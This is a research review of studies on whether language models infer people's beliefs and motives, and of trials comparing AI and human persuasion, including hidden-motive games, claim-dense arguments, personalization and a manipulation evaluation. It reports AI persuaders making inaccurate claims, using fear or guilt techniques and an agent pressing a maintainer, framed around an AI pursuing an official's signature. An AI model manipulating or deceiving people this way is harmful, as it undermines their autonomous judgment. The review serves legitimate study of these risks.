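If models lack a general skill, developers might try to teach it. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it answers a question correctly. Similar training on mathematics and logic puzzles has produced skills that carry over to other problems.

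The model improved a lot on the tests it was trained on. Its score on one set of questions about conversations rose from 27% to 91.5%. But on a benchmark kept out of training, every trained version scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the original model. The gains didn't even transfer to a different type of question about the same kind of conversation. The model that scored 91.5% on questions with two possible answers did slightly worse than the original when it had to list the characters who knew a certain fact. A model that had learned to track what each character knew should have been able to do both.

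After training, the model did better on story questions that involved more levels of belief, which people find harder. A first-order question is about where Anne thinks the marble is, and a fourth-order question is about where Anne thinks that Ben thinks that Carla thinks that Dan thinks it is. Before training, the model scored 66% on first-order questions and 34% on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three levels, it scored 73%, 78% and 87% on those, and 94% on the fourth, which it hadn't been trained on. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had probably found a pattern in the templates that generated the stories, although they didn't identify it.

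During training, accuracy on the practised tests rose with each pass through the practice questions, while accuracy on the others stayed flat, so more practice of the same kind would probably not have helped. But the model was small and had only 900 examples from each set. De Haan and colleagues' results suggest that broader training may work better, since reasoning models did better on altered stories even though their developers have mostly concentrated on subjects such as mathematics and programming.

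### Tracking beliefs inside the model

Researchers can't always distinguish reasoning from pattern matching by a model's answers alone, so some examine its internal activity. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect from this activity whether a character's belief was true, separately from whether the model had the facts right. Altering the activity sharply changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions, so the model was apparently using this information.

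Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) traced the process in more detail in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3 70B stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The model attaches a kind of tag to each character, container and drink, marking the order in which they appear. When asked what one character believes, the model uses the tags to look back and find the matching drink. If the story says one character can see the other, a further tag links them, and the model updates the first character's beliefs. The researchers tested this by copying tags from one story into another and checking that the answers changed as predicted.

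This is good evidence against the idea that models only repeat the answers to familiar puzzles. In these stories, the model records who knows what and uses that record to answer. But the same model, Llama 3 70B, did badly on Nickel and colleagues' transparent-container tasks, so a mechanism that works on simple stories evidently doesn't guarantee the right answer on slightly different ones. The mechanism also handles only part of what a causal theory of mind requires. It tracks which drink a character believes is in the cup, but not whether he is thirsty or what he would do about it.

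These internal records seem to improve with model size and further training. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers read characters' beliefs more accurately from larger models, and from models trained further after learning to predict text. Such studies need access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers have mostly done them on open-weight models that are now one or more generations old.

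### Which failures might last

A failure is more likely to last if it persists after researchers enlarge the model, let it reason before answering, and train it on similar tasks. People also need to pass the same test, because otherwise the question may be at fault. By this standard, GPT-3.5's trouble with misleading labels was temporary, since reasoning models have largely overcome it. The failure with objects in plain view has so far persisted when models reason first, but these studies didn't show that people would answer differently. The excess of false beliefs got worse when some models reasoned, so it is worth testing on newer ones. The failure that Sarangi and Salam found persisted after training on similar tasks, but they showed this only in a small model.

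None of these studies tested a model newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so they don't show whether the strongest systems of late 2026 still make these mistakes. Many of the old failures have disappeared, but nobody has published results from Muchovej and colleagues' consistency checks for the newer models, so we can't conclude that these models have a single causal theory of mind.

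Nearly all of the tests are about beliefs, which is their most important limitation for this question. Nickel and colleagues say that their questions leave out reasoning about desires, and Trott and colleagues' passages are only about where people think objects are. The few results on motives are worse. GPT-4o's guesses about desires were much less consistent than its guesses about beliefs. De Haan and colleagues discuss benchmark results for ten models that read about someone moving around a home and answered questions about his beliefs and goals. All ten did worse on goals. OpenAI's o1 got about 95% of the belief questions right but no more than 60% of the goal questions.

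This gap has appeared both in models that reason at length and in models that don't, which makes it a better candidate for a lasting defect than the failures on the popcorn stories. But part of the gap may come from the benchmark, which replaced the names of objects and places with letters because some of the original stories defied common sense. This also removed useful clues. A man walking to the fridge probably wants food, for example, but a model can't infer that if the fridge is called "location C". The best models in the comparison also date from 2024 and early 2025.

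Even the tests that include desires cover simple ones, such as whether Jason likes apples. They rarely involve conflicting motives, such as those of an official who cares about both her career and the rules, and they often include a statement of what the character wants. Moore and colleagues' persuasion game comes closer to the official's case, because the player has to find out what the other side values. A model could answer every question about Sam, Adu and Jason correctly and still not know what the official wants, because her story doesn't include that information.

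## Can models find out a hidden motive and act on it?

To influence the grid official without already knowing her motives, a system would first have to find them out and then use what it had learned. Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, MindGames, tests both steps. In three experiments, they compared o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, with people doing the same job. o3 nearly always failed when the target was a simple program that answered questions but volunteered nothing. When the targets were people, o3 succeeded at least as often as human persuaders did, while asking the targets almost nothing.

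### Two facts to reveal and two to hold back

Each game has three proposals, and each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes. In one game the proposals are policies on language models, and the attributes are the safety and control of the models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and it prefers whichever proposal scores best on the effects it knows. The persuader wins if the target ends up choosing the proposal that the researchers told the persuader to promote.

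In Moore and colleagues' worked example, the target likes all three attributes and starts out preferring proposal C, while the persuader wants the target to choose A. In the table below, a proposal gains 1 point for raising an attribute the target likes and loses 1 for lowering it. The starting scores are invented, but the four new facts come from the example.

| What the persuader has revealed so far | A | B | C | Target's choice |
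|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also, C reduces safety and control | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B speeds up development and increases trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to stop after the second fact, because telling the target everything leads it to choose B. Praising A isn't enough, because the target keeps its earlier choice when two proposals tie. The right facts also depend on what the target wants. If it disliked fast development, the first fact would count against A.

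In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target likes and which facts it already has. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find this out in conversation.

A persuader who reveals facts at random will sometimes win by luck. Of the nine facts, two have to come out, two have to stay hidden and five make no difference. If the persuader picks a fact at random n times, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is:

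(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both damaging facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance that both useful facts then come up. The product is highest when n is 6, at 0.22 × 0.34, or about 7.5%. Moore and colleagues used this as their baseline for chance in the second and third experiments, and used 10% in the first.

### A bot and two kinds of human target

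In the first experiment, the target was a bot that chose strictly by its score. It answered truthfully when the persuader asked about its knowledge or preferences, but it gave no information unprompted, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second, people played the target, using likes and dislikes that the researchers assigned, and earned a $1 bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, people acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a short survey. The table shows how often the persuader won.

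| Target | o3, hidden | Human persuaders, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuaders, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the bot's motives were hidden, o3 did no better than chance against it and significantly worse than people. Once its motives were revealed, o3 was much better than people at working out which two facts to mention, while people did no better than before. People seem to have found this calculation difficult, whereas o3 had trouble getting the information it needed. Each result is based on about 200 games.

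One of o3's lost games shows how this happened. o3 opened by praising a proposal because it would speed up development and build public trust, and it repeated the pitch in its next two messages. It didn't check whether the bot liked these things until its fourth message, and the bot replied that it disliked both. o3 later claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was a "10-point swing", but the bot's choice depended only on the direction of an effect, not its size. By contrast, a person who won a different game began by asking the bot what it was choosing and what it liked and disliked.

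o3's opening pitch would have been a sensible guess with most human audiences, who would presumably rather trust a technology than not. But the researchers had varied the bot's likes and dislikes at random, so knowing what people usually want was no help. On average, o3 asked the bot about what it knew or liked 4.7 times in each hidden game and revealed 5.3 facts, more than twice as many as it needed to win. People asked 6.1 times and revealed 2.5 facts.

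### How much the human games show

The results with human targets are much less certain. Of the 413 games in the second experiment, Moore and colleagues excluded 47 that the players didn't finish and 182 in which the target's first choice, made before any persuasion, was not the best one under the assigned values. This left 184. Of the 422 games in the third experiment, they excluded 52 that were unfinished and 224 because of the target's first choice, which left 146. After these exclusions, o3's 94% represents 17 wins in 18 games, and its 43% represents 10 wins in 23.

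o3's lead over human persuaders in hidden games was not significant in either experiment. Its lead in revealed games was significant in the second. In the third, it was significant at first but narrowly missed (p = 0.051) once the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses at once. If the games with unexpected first choices go back in, o3's lead in the third experiment is significant in both conditions. But some of those targets may have preferred the persuader's proposal before the conversation began. The exclusions were also uneven, removing three-quarters of o3's finished games in that experiment and about half of the human persuaders'.

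The 7.5% baseline also seems too low for human targets. A confused person who picked one of the three proposals at random would choose the persuader's a third of the time, about as often as the human persuaders won hidden games. Moore and colleagues report no comparison group of people who chose twice without talking to a persuader. So it is safer to conclude that o3 did about as well as human persuaders in hidden games than that either was very persuasive. Other researchers have measured AI persuasion in much larger trials, but without hiding and revealing motives in this way.

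### What o3 did instead of asking

o3 asked human targets even fewer questions than it had asked the bot, averaging 0.4 per hidden game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. Moore and colleagues think cooperative people volunteer much of what o3 fails to seek. In one hidden game about school lunches, the target objected that proposal A would be good for animals and would also keep plenty of choice for students. o3 hadn't asked, but it now knew what the target was looking for. It replied that too much choice leads children to throw food away, up to a fifth of their trays, and the target came round to proposal B. The game's description contains no such figure.

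But volunteered information can't be the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen if it had heard the facts from each conversation with a person. In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3 would have won 2% of the time persuading the bot, compared with 51% persuading people. Human persuaders would have won 2% of the time, compared with 34%. If the persuaders had used what people told them to pick the right two facts, those facts would have convinced the bot too.

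Some of the difference comes from ties, because the bot always kept its earlier choice when two proposals scored the same, whereas a person could agree to the persuader's proposal without ending up worse off. Under their assigned values, people almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have, so o3 wasn't winning mainly by tricking them into mistakes. The rest may come from rhetoric, such as the argument about wasted food, and in the third experiment from persuading people to care about different things.

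Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 benefited from flooding the conversation with facts, but their checks give this little support. The number of different facts a persuader revealed didn't predict success in either experiment with human targets. In the second experiment, longer messages were associated with fewer wins once the researchers controlled for who was persuading.

An official who complains in her first reply that there's no table of clauses reveals something about her motives without being asked, while one who answers only "refused" is more like the bot. Moore and colleagues expect that human persuaders might also do better than o3 with targets who examine arguments carefully, as an official should, but they haven't tested this.

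### Why the bot was so hard for o3

Moore and colleagues favour the explanation that o3 has only an associative theory of mind. A persuader with a causal model of the target would notice gaps in that model and ask about them. People's questions to the bot rose from 3.4 in revealed games to 6.1 in hidden ones, while o3's rose only from 3.3 to 4.7. But the researchers accept that weak planning over several turns, or a mismatch between o3 and a partner that doesn't converse like a person, could produce the same behaviour.

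Their earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, is evidence for weak planning. It tested the older o1-preview, which normally won no more than about 20% of games in which the bot's motives were hidden. When the model had to choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80%, about as many as when it was told the bot's motives. Showing it one successful game first raised its success rate to 60%, but a hint that it might want to ask questions didn't help. It could evidently use the answers once it had them, so it failed mainly because it didn't ask. But it played only 20 games of each version, so its true success rate when forced to choose could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

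Some older models that didn't reason at length also asked more questions in these versions, but they won no more often. Moore and colleagues could reply that o1-preview was still only matching the bot's likes to the available facts, which doesn't require a causal theory of mind. That may be right, but a persuader who reliably asks and then matches well would get the signature with or without one.

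The bot's unhelpfulness can't fully explain the result, because human persuaders did better with the same bot. A language model decided whether each message contained a question or a fact, and it missed eight of the 34 messages containing facts in a sample that a person checked. These errors are unlikely to explain a success rate of 6%, because o3 won most of its revealed games with the same model classifying its messages.

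The most likely cause therefore seems to be that the models are poor at gathering information over several turns. Developers could probably reduce this by giving better instructions or by training models on tasks that reward asking questions. The published results for this game stop at o3, so they don't show whether newer models still have this weakness.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model could handle much of what makes the official difficult. The bot has only three motives, which never change, and it reports them truthfully when asked, whereas the official's own account of her motives may be wrong.

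### When the other side might mislead

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested whether language models could work out each other's priorities from a negotiation. Pairs of models bargained over five issues in a job offer or a supply contract, and each model had a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth to it. The researchers told the models to describe their priorities honestly in half of the 160 negotiations and allowed them to mislead in the other half.

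Afterwards, the models identified the issue that mattered most to their partner 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Their confidence was hardly any higher when they were right than when they were wrong. For a persuader, this could be worse than the errors themselves, because a system that can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones has no basis for deciding when to ask another question.

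The models also made poor use of what they might have learned. On one of the five issues, both sides wanted the same outcome, as when an employer and a new employee would both like an early start date. They only had to notice this to get it, but they missed it in 76.6% of their deals, compared with 75.2% if deals were picked at random from those acceptable to both sides. Nearly all the negotiations still ended in agreement, so a reader of the transcripts might have thought the two sides understood each other well. People often make the same mistake by assuming that the other side must want the opposite of what they want.

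Li and colleagues then gave the finished transcripts to models that had not taken part but had their own private points tables. These models correctly named a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when their table matched that negotiator's priorities, but 51.6% of the time when it had opposite priorities, even though the transcripts were the same. Some of their apparent insight therefore came from assuming that the negotiator shared their priorities. A system whose goal is a quick grid connection might similarly overestimate how much the official cares about speed.

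Both sides in these negotiations were language models, so the results don't show how well a model would infer a person's motives. Some transcripts may also have contained too little evidence for anyone to identify the top priority, especially when a model was allowed to mislead.

### Controlling what people see

An AI agent can also change what people believe without asking or telling them anything. Slater and colleagues tested this by giving models goals for what characters in a simulated building should believe. In one task, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing the laptop is in the break room, while it is actually at reception. The model can move people and objects between rooms, put objects in closed containers and change details such as the laptop's charge. Characters go wherever the model sends them and believe what they last saw. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop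 into the break room, send her to the cafeteria, then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combine up to three goals, some of them about what one character thinks another believes.

Slater and colleagues gave 600 of these tasks to each of six models, and divided the same 600 among 40 paid volunteers, who used a drag-and-drop version. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to outperform the volunteers. Its lead came entirely from tasks that required a false belief, where it succeeded 79.5% of the time and the volunteers 54.8%. On tasks that required only true beliefs, GPT-5 and the volunteers both succeeded nearly 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 47.5% of the false-belief tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, succeeded on one of 440.

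This suggests rapid progress, although some of the difference is between small, cheap models and large ones. The human score is also a modest standard, because the volunteers were new to the task. Slater and colleagues expect people with more expertise and motivation to do better in real situations. GPT-5's results varied more than people's when the researchers changed the setting of the same tasks, for example from a hospital to a wedding reception, so it may have relied partly on verbal associations unrelated to the task's logic.

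The researchers also turned each task into a set of written questions about a story with the same structure. GPT-5 completed 74 of the false-belief tasks despite getting a matching question wrong, and failed 62 after answering all the matching questions correctly. Its answers to the written questions therefore poorly predicted which beliefs it could bring about.

These tasks are about beliefs, not motives. The researchers tell the model exactly which beliefs to produce, so it never has to decide which ones would be useful. Slater and colleagues say their results offer no insight into how models would handle desires or intentions. An agent with this skill might be able to keep the official from learning that the local grid is full, but that would help only if she cares about capacity. The agent would also have less control over her than over Olivia, who has to wait in the cafeteria while someone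 moves the laptop.

### Agents among real people

There is little evidence about how well AI agents read motives when they deal with real people over weeks, and most of it is anecdotal. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. The offer showed what the customer wanted and how strongly, but Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. Other customers talked it into discounts, it gave some items away, and the shop lost money.

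Most of the customers' motives were easy to discover, since people generally want to pay less. Claude's mistake was to give customers what they asked for even when this was bad for the shop. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant was partly responsible. Newer versions of Claude did better in a second trial, although employees could still talk them into bad decisions. These failures are weak evidence that the models misread people, because a shopkeeper can understand that someone wants a discount and still be too eager to please. A system trained to bargain hard might make better use of the same understanding.

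In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent had pressed a software maintainer, the person who looks after a piece of software and decides which changes to accept, and that the maintainer had refused. The refusal alone doesn't show that the agent misunderstood the maintainer's motives. It may have understood them and had nothing to offer, or the maintainer may have been following a rule that no message would have changed. Rules can protect the grid official in a similar way. If a connection needs a colleague's signature as well as hers, a system that understands her motives perfectly must still persuade the colleague.

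## Does knowing the person make AI persuasion stronger?

To get the grid official's signature, an AI system could learn about her and tailor its arguments to her, an approach called personalization, or it could use the arguments that work best on most people. Researchers have compared these approaches by giving only some AI persuaders information about their targets. In the largest trials, personalization helped only slightly, which suggests that persuasion doesn't depend mostly on understanding the individual.

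### Less than half a point

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to change their minds, then rated it again. In the average condition, the conversation moved people's final ratings by 9.4 percentage points compared with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

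The researchers tried three ways of personalizing:

- They added the participant's first rating, and her written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They gave models further training on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine other facts about the participant, such as her age, education and political party.
- They trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. It picked the best of 12 or 20 drafts, and in half of the conversations it could use the participant's personal information to do so.

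On average, these methods made the models 0.43 points more persuasive, and none added more than 1 point. But telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as it could.

Two of the other prompts called for more attention to the individual. In moral reframing, the persuader presents the case in terms of the other person's moral values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Both did significantly worse than the basic prompt. This is some evidence against the view that good persuaders succeed by listening, but the conversations could last no more than ten turns, so a model that used some of them to listen had fewer left for arguing. The models may also have been bad at listening, as o3 seemed to be in MindGames.

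One possible reason for such a small gain from personalization is that people don't differ much in which arguments move them. Suppose one argument moves half of all people by 10.5 points and the other half by 9.5, while a second argument does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone would move people by 10 points on average. Giving each person the better one would move them by 10.5, so even perfect knowledge of everyone would add only half a point. Another possible reason is that people do differ, but the models couldn't work out which arguments to use from the information they had.

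The models without personal information could still get some from participants' replies. If someone says in her first reply that she is worried about the cost, the model can respond to that worry without a profile. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the benefit of having information in advance. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. Some of that advantage may come from responding to what people say, though a conversation also leaves room for more arguments.

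### Competing with champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them a further 4.6 points.

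The AI systems wrote much faster than the human debaters. An average debater's message had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while an average AI message had 294 words and arrived in under a second. To narrow the gap, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. These debaters then made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Under these limits, the estimated difference in effect between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

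The tie says something about how much understanding matters in this kind of conversation. The debaters had a human theory of mind and years of practice at changing minds. When both sides had the same time and space, none of this gave the debaters a measurable advantage. In 71% of the human persuaders' conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. (They chose their own approach, so they may have used those methods on the more difficult people.)

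Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive mainly because it made more fact-checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. The pattern was weaker in the earlier experiments, where the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between all conditions.

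The claims themselves may not explain this result, because the restrictions changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, and a fast stream of long messages may leave people less time to think of objections. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The claims didn't have to be true. The total number of claims was a better predictor than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

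### Many claims instead of the right one

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations for why more claims would persuade more people, which they can't distinguish with their data. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A long list might make a case look strong regardless of what is on it. Or a persuader who makes more claims might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person, in which case making many claims would be a substitute for knowing that person.

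Suppose a system could make 100 claims in favour of the grid connection, and any one of three would persuade the official. A system that understood her would need to make only one claim. A system that made 12 of the claims at random, as many as the restricted AI made, would have a 32% chance of including at least one of the three. With 37 claims, the chance would rise to 75%.

This assumes that the other claims do no harm. If three of them would put her off for good, such as the remark that the minister has been asking about delays, the chance of including something that wins her over while avoiding everything that puts her off is 22% with 12 claims and 19% with 37, so the extra claims no longer help. Volume can replace knowledge of a person only when the wrong arguments do little harm, which is probably the case for most people filling in a survey about public policy. With the bot in MindGames,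 revealing one fact too many lost the game.

The personalization results are weak evidence against the idea that AI succeeds by finding the right claim for each person. If people differed greatly in which claims moved them, a model given someone's reasons for her opinion should have been able to start with the right claims and gain more than 0.43 points. If one of the other two explanations is right, persuading someone on these issues takes little information about her, so the system isn't compensating for a lack of it.

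### Trials in which tailoring helped

Some smaller studies seem to show that knowing the person matters much more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a topic such as school uniforms with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent had six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant. Human debaters didn't do significantly better when they had the facts.

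The original paper also said that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but this was a calculation error. In a September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that the facts increased the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The experiment was too small to rule out either no benefit or a very large one. It is still good evidence that GPT-4 with personal information could out-argue ordinary people, but much weaker evidence that the information was the reason.

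In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) matched messages to people's personalities. They asked GPT-3 to write one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants rated the two against each other, then filled in a personality questionnaire. More extraverted people tended to favour the extraverted advertisement. Results were similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. The effects largely persisted when the researchers told people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities.

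But comparing a matching message with a mismatched one may exaggerate the benefit of matching. An extravert might prefer the extraverted advertisement only because the quiet one puts him off, and he might like a good generic advertisement just as much. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) separated the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching by comparing both kinds of message with generic ones in two studies of donation appeals. Messages personalized for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. A system that guesses wrongly about the official could therefore be less persuasive than one that sends a generic message.

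The most impressive case of tailoring involves conspiracy theories. Many psychologists think people hold these beliefs because they meet some psychological need, which would explain why evidence rarely changes them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the evidence people usually hear is not compelling enough and doesn't address their particular reasons. They had 2,190 believers explain their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against them. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. (Costello and colleagues have since published what they describe as a correction archive of the data, so the exact figures may need updating.)

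The model responded to what the believer thought the evidence was. It didn't need to know her motives, such as a wish to feel that someone is in control of events. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, that the needs behind these beliefs probably remained after the conversation. He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards. The system weakened a belief without discovering why the person wanted to hold it, but this may also be why it didn't weaken the belief further.

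The table shows how differently these researchers tested personalization.

| Trial | What the AI knew | Form of persuasion | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | First rating, reasons for it and, in some conditions, nine other facts | Conversations averaging seven turns | AI with and without the information |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Short debates in three stages | AI and people, each with and without the information |
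| Matz and colleagues, first two studies | One personality trait | Short advertisements | A matching advertisement and its opposite |
| Costello and colleagues | The believer's own reasons | Conversations | Strength of belief before and after |

Message length could explain much of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and an advertisement is also short. Knowing the person could help a persuader choose its arguments when it has room for only three or four sentences, but a persuader with room for 37 claims can include nearly everything. If this is right, personalization would matter more in a two-line email to the official than in a long conversation with her. This explanation fits these results, but no trial has varied both message length and the information about the person. It also doesn't fit an earlier experiment,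 *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), in which GPT-4 wrote single messages for particular voters. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* lists that experiment among the studies that found no benefit from personalization.

The trials may also have given the models too little information about each person. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) discusses the argument that effective personalization needs richer psychological information, such as personality or moral values, not just demographics. That is plausible, but Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each person's own explanation of their opinion, which reveals much more than their age, and still found a gain of less than a point. None of these trials gave a system as much information about a person as a close colleague would have after ten years.

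### Getting people to act

The researchers who tested AI against debaters also ran a donation trial, which measured what people did rather than what they thought. It involved 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked by text to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic. But the canvassers had to type, and they normally talk to people face to face.

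Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, talking to an AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. In the second experiment, prompting the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight prompts for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points.

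The best prompt let the model choose among all the techniques, and it increased signing by 23.7 points. The next best, which had the model help people plan when and how they would act, increased it by 21.2 points. If choosing the right technique for each person mattered a lot, the gap might have been larger than 2.5 points, although the model may also have chosen badly.

The petition experiments weaken claim density as a full explanation of AI influence, but they don't show that understanding people accounts for the rest. All eight prompts worked fairly well. The AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, so it was mostly getting them to act on a view they already had. The official might be in this position if she favours the connection but hasn't got round to the file. If she opposes it, the opinion experiments are more relevant, but they don't show that a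 change of opinion would lead to a signature.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in trials where an AI asked people for charitable donations. Varying how emotional the AI sounded, or what personality it seemed to have, affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it, but didn't consistently change what they decided to give. An AI that seems to understand people isn't necessarily better at getting them to act.

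### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people who had taken part in the opinion experiments 5 to 10 months earlier. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation trial, the researchers also gave people who had taken part in it another £1, and could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the canvassers.

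The effects had lasted better over shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Costello and colleagues' effect lasted at least two months. How much the fading matters depends on the system's goal. If the goal requires only one signature, it doesn't matter if the official later returns to her old opinion. If it requires her continued cooperation, the system would have to keep persuading her, and nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or gradually annoy her.

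### Pressure and deception

These trials mostly tested arguments, but a system might also use manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested this in its Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements while the model secretly tried to steer them. In some conversations, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In others, they gave it the same hidden goal but didn't mention those techniques and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

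In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The instructions to manipulate did help with some other tasks, such as reversing people's preferences between supplements, but they didn't make the model significantly better than the cards at getting people to give up bonus money to try one.

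So more pressure didn't reliably produce more influence. But the experiment didn't test whether the model could find each participant's weak points, so pressure might work better when it fits the person. For example, a reminder of the deadline might frighten an official who is worried about her career but irritate one who isn't.

Knowing the population still seems to matter. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A system that had learned from feedback how to steer British volunteers might have to relearn much of it elsewhere.

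### One person with good reasons to refuse

Everyone in these trials chose to take part, and most were paid online volunteers. In the debater experiments, they typically spent 14 minutes reading and answering messages, whereas the official may stop reading after the second paragraph. The trials also used text and paired people with strangers, so they don't show how AI would compare with someone the official already trusts, such as a colleague who talks to her in person.

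The averages also hide differences between people. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that a quarter of the group moved by 52 and the rest, perhaps including people like the official, didn't move at all.

Some evidence suggests that initial disagreement is not much protection against AI persuasion. In the debater study, 48% of the people who initially disagreed with the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for groups of human persuaders. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 on a scale, though, has presumably switched sides without changing her mind much. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people who disagreed by an estimated 26.5 points. But in Salvi and colleagues' debates, even GPT-4 with personal information had no significant advantage over people on the topics where opinions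 were strongest, although the estimate was imprecise.

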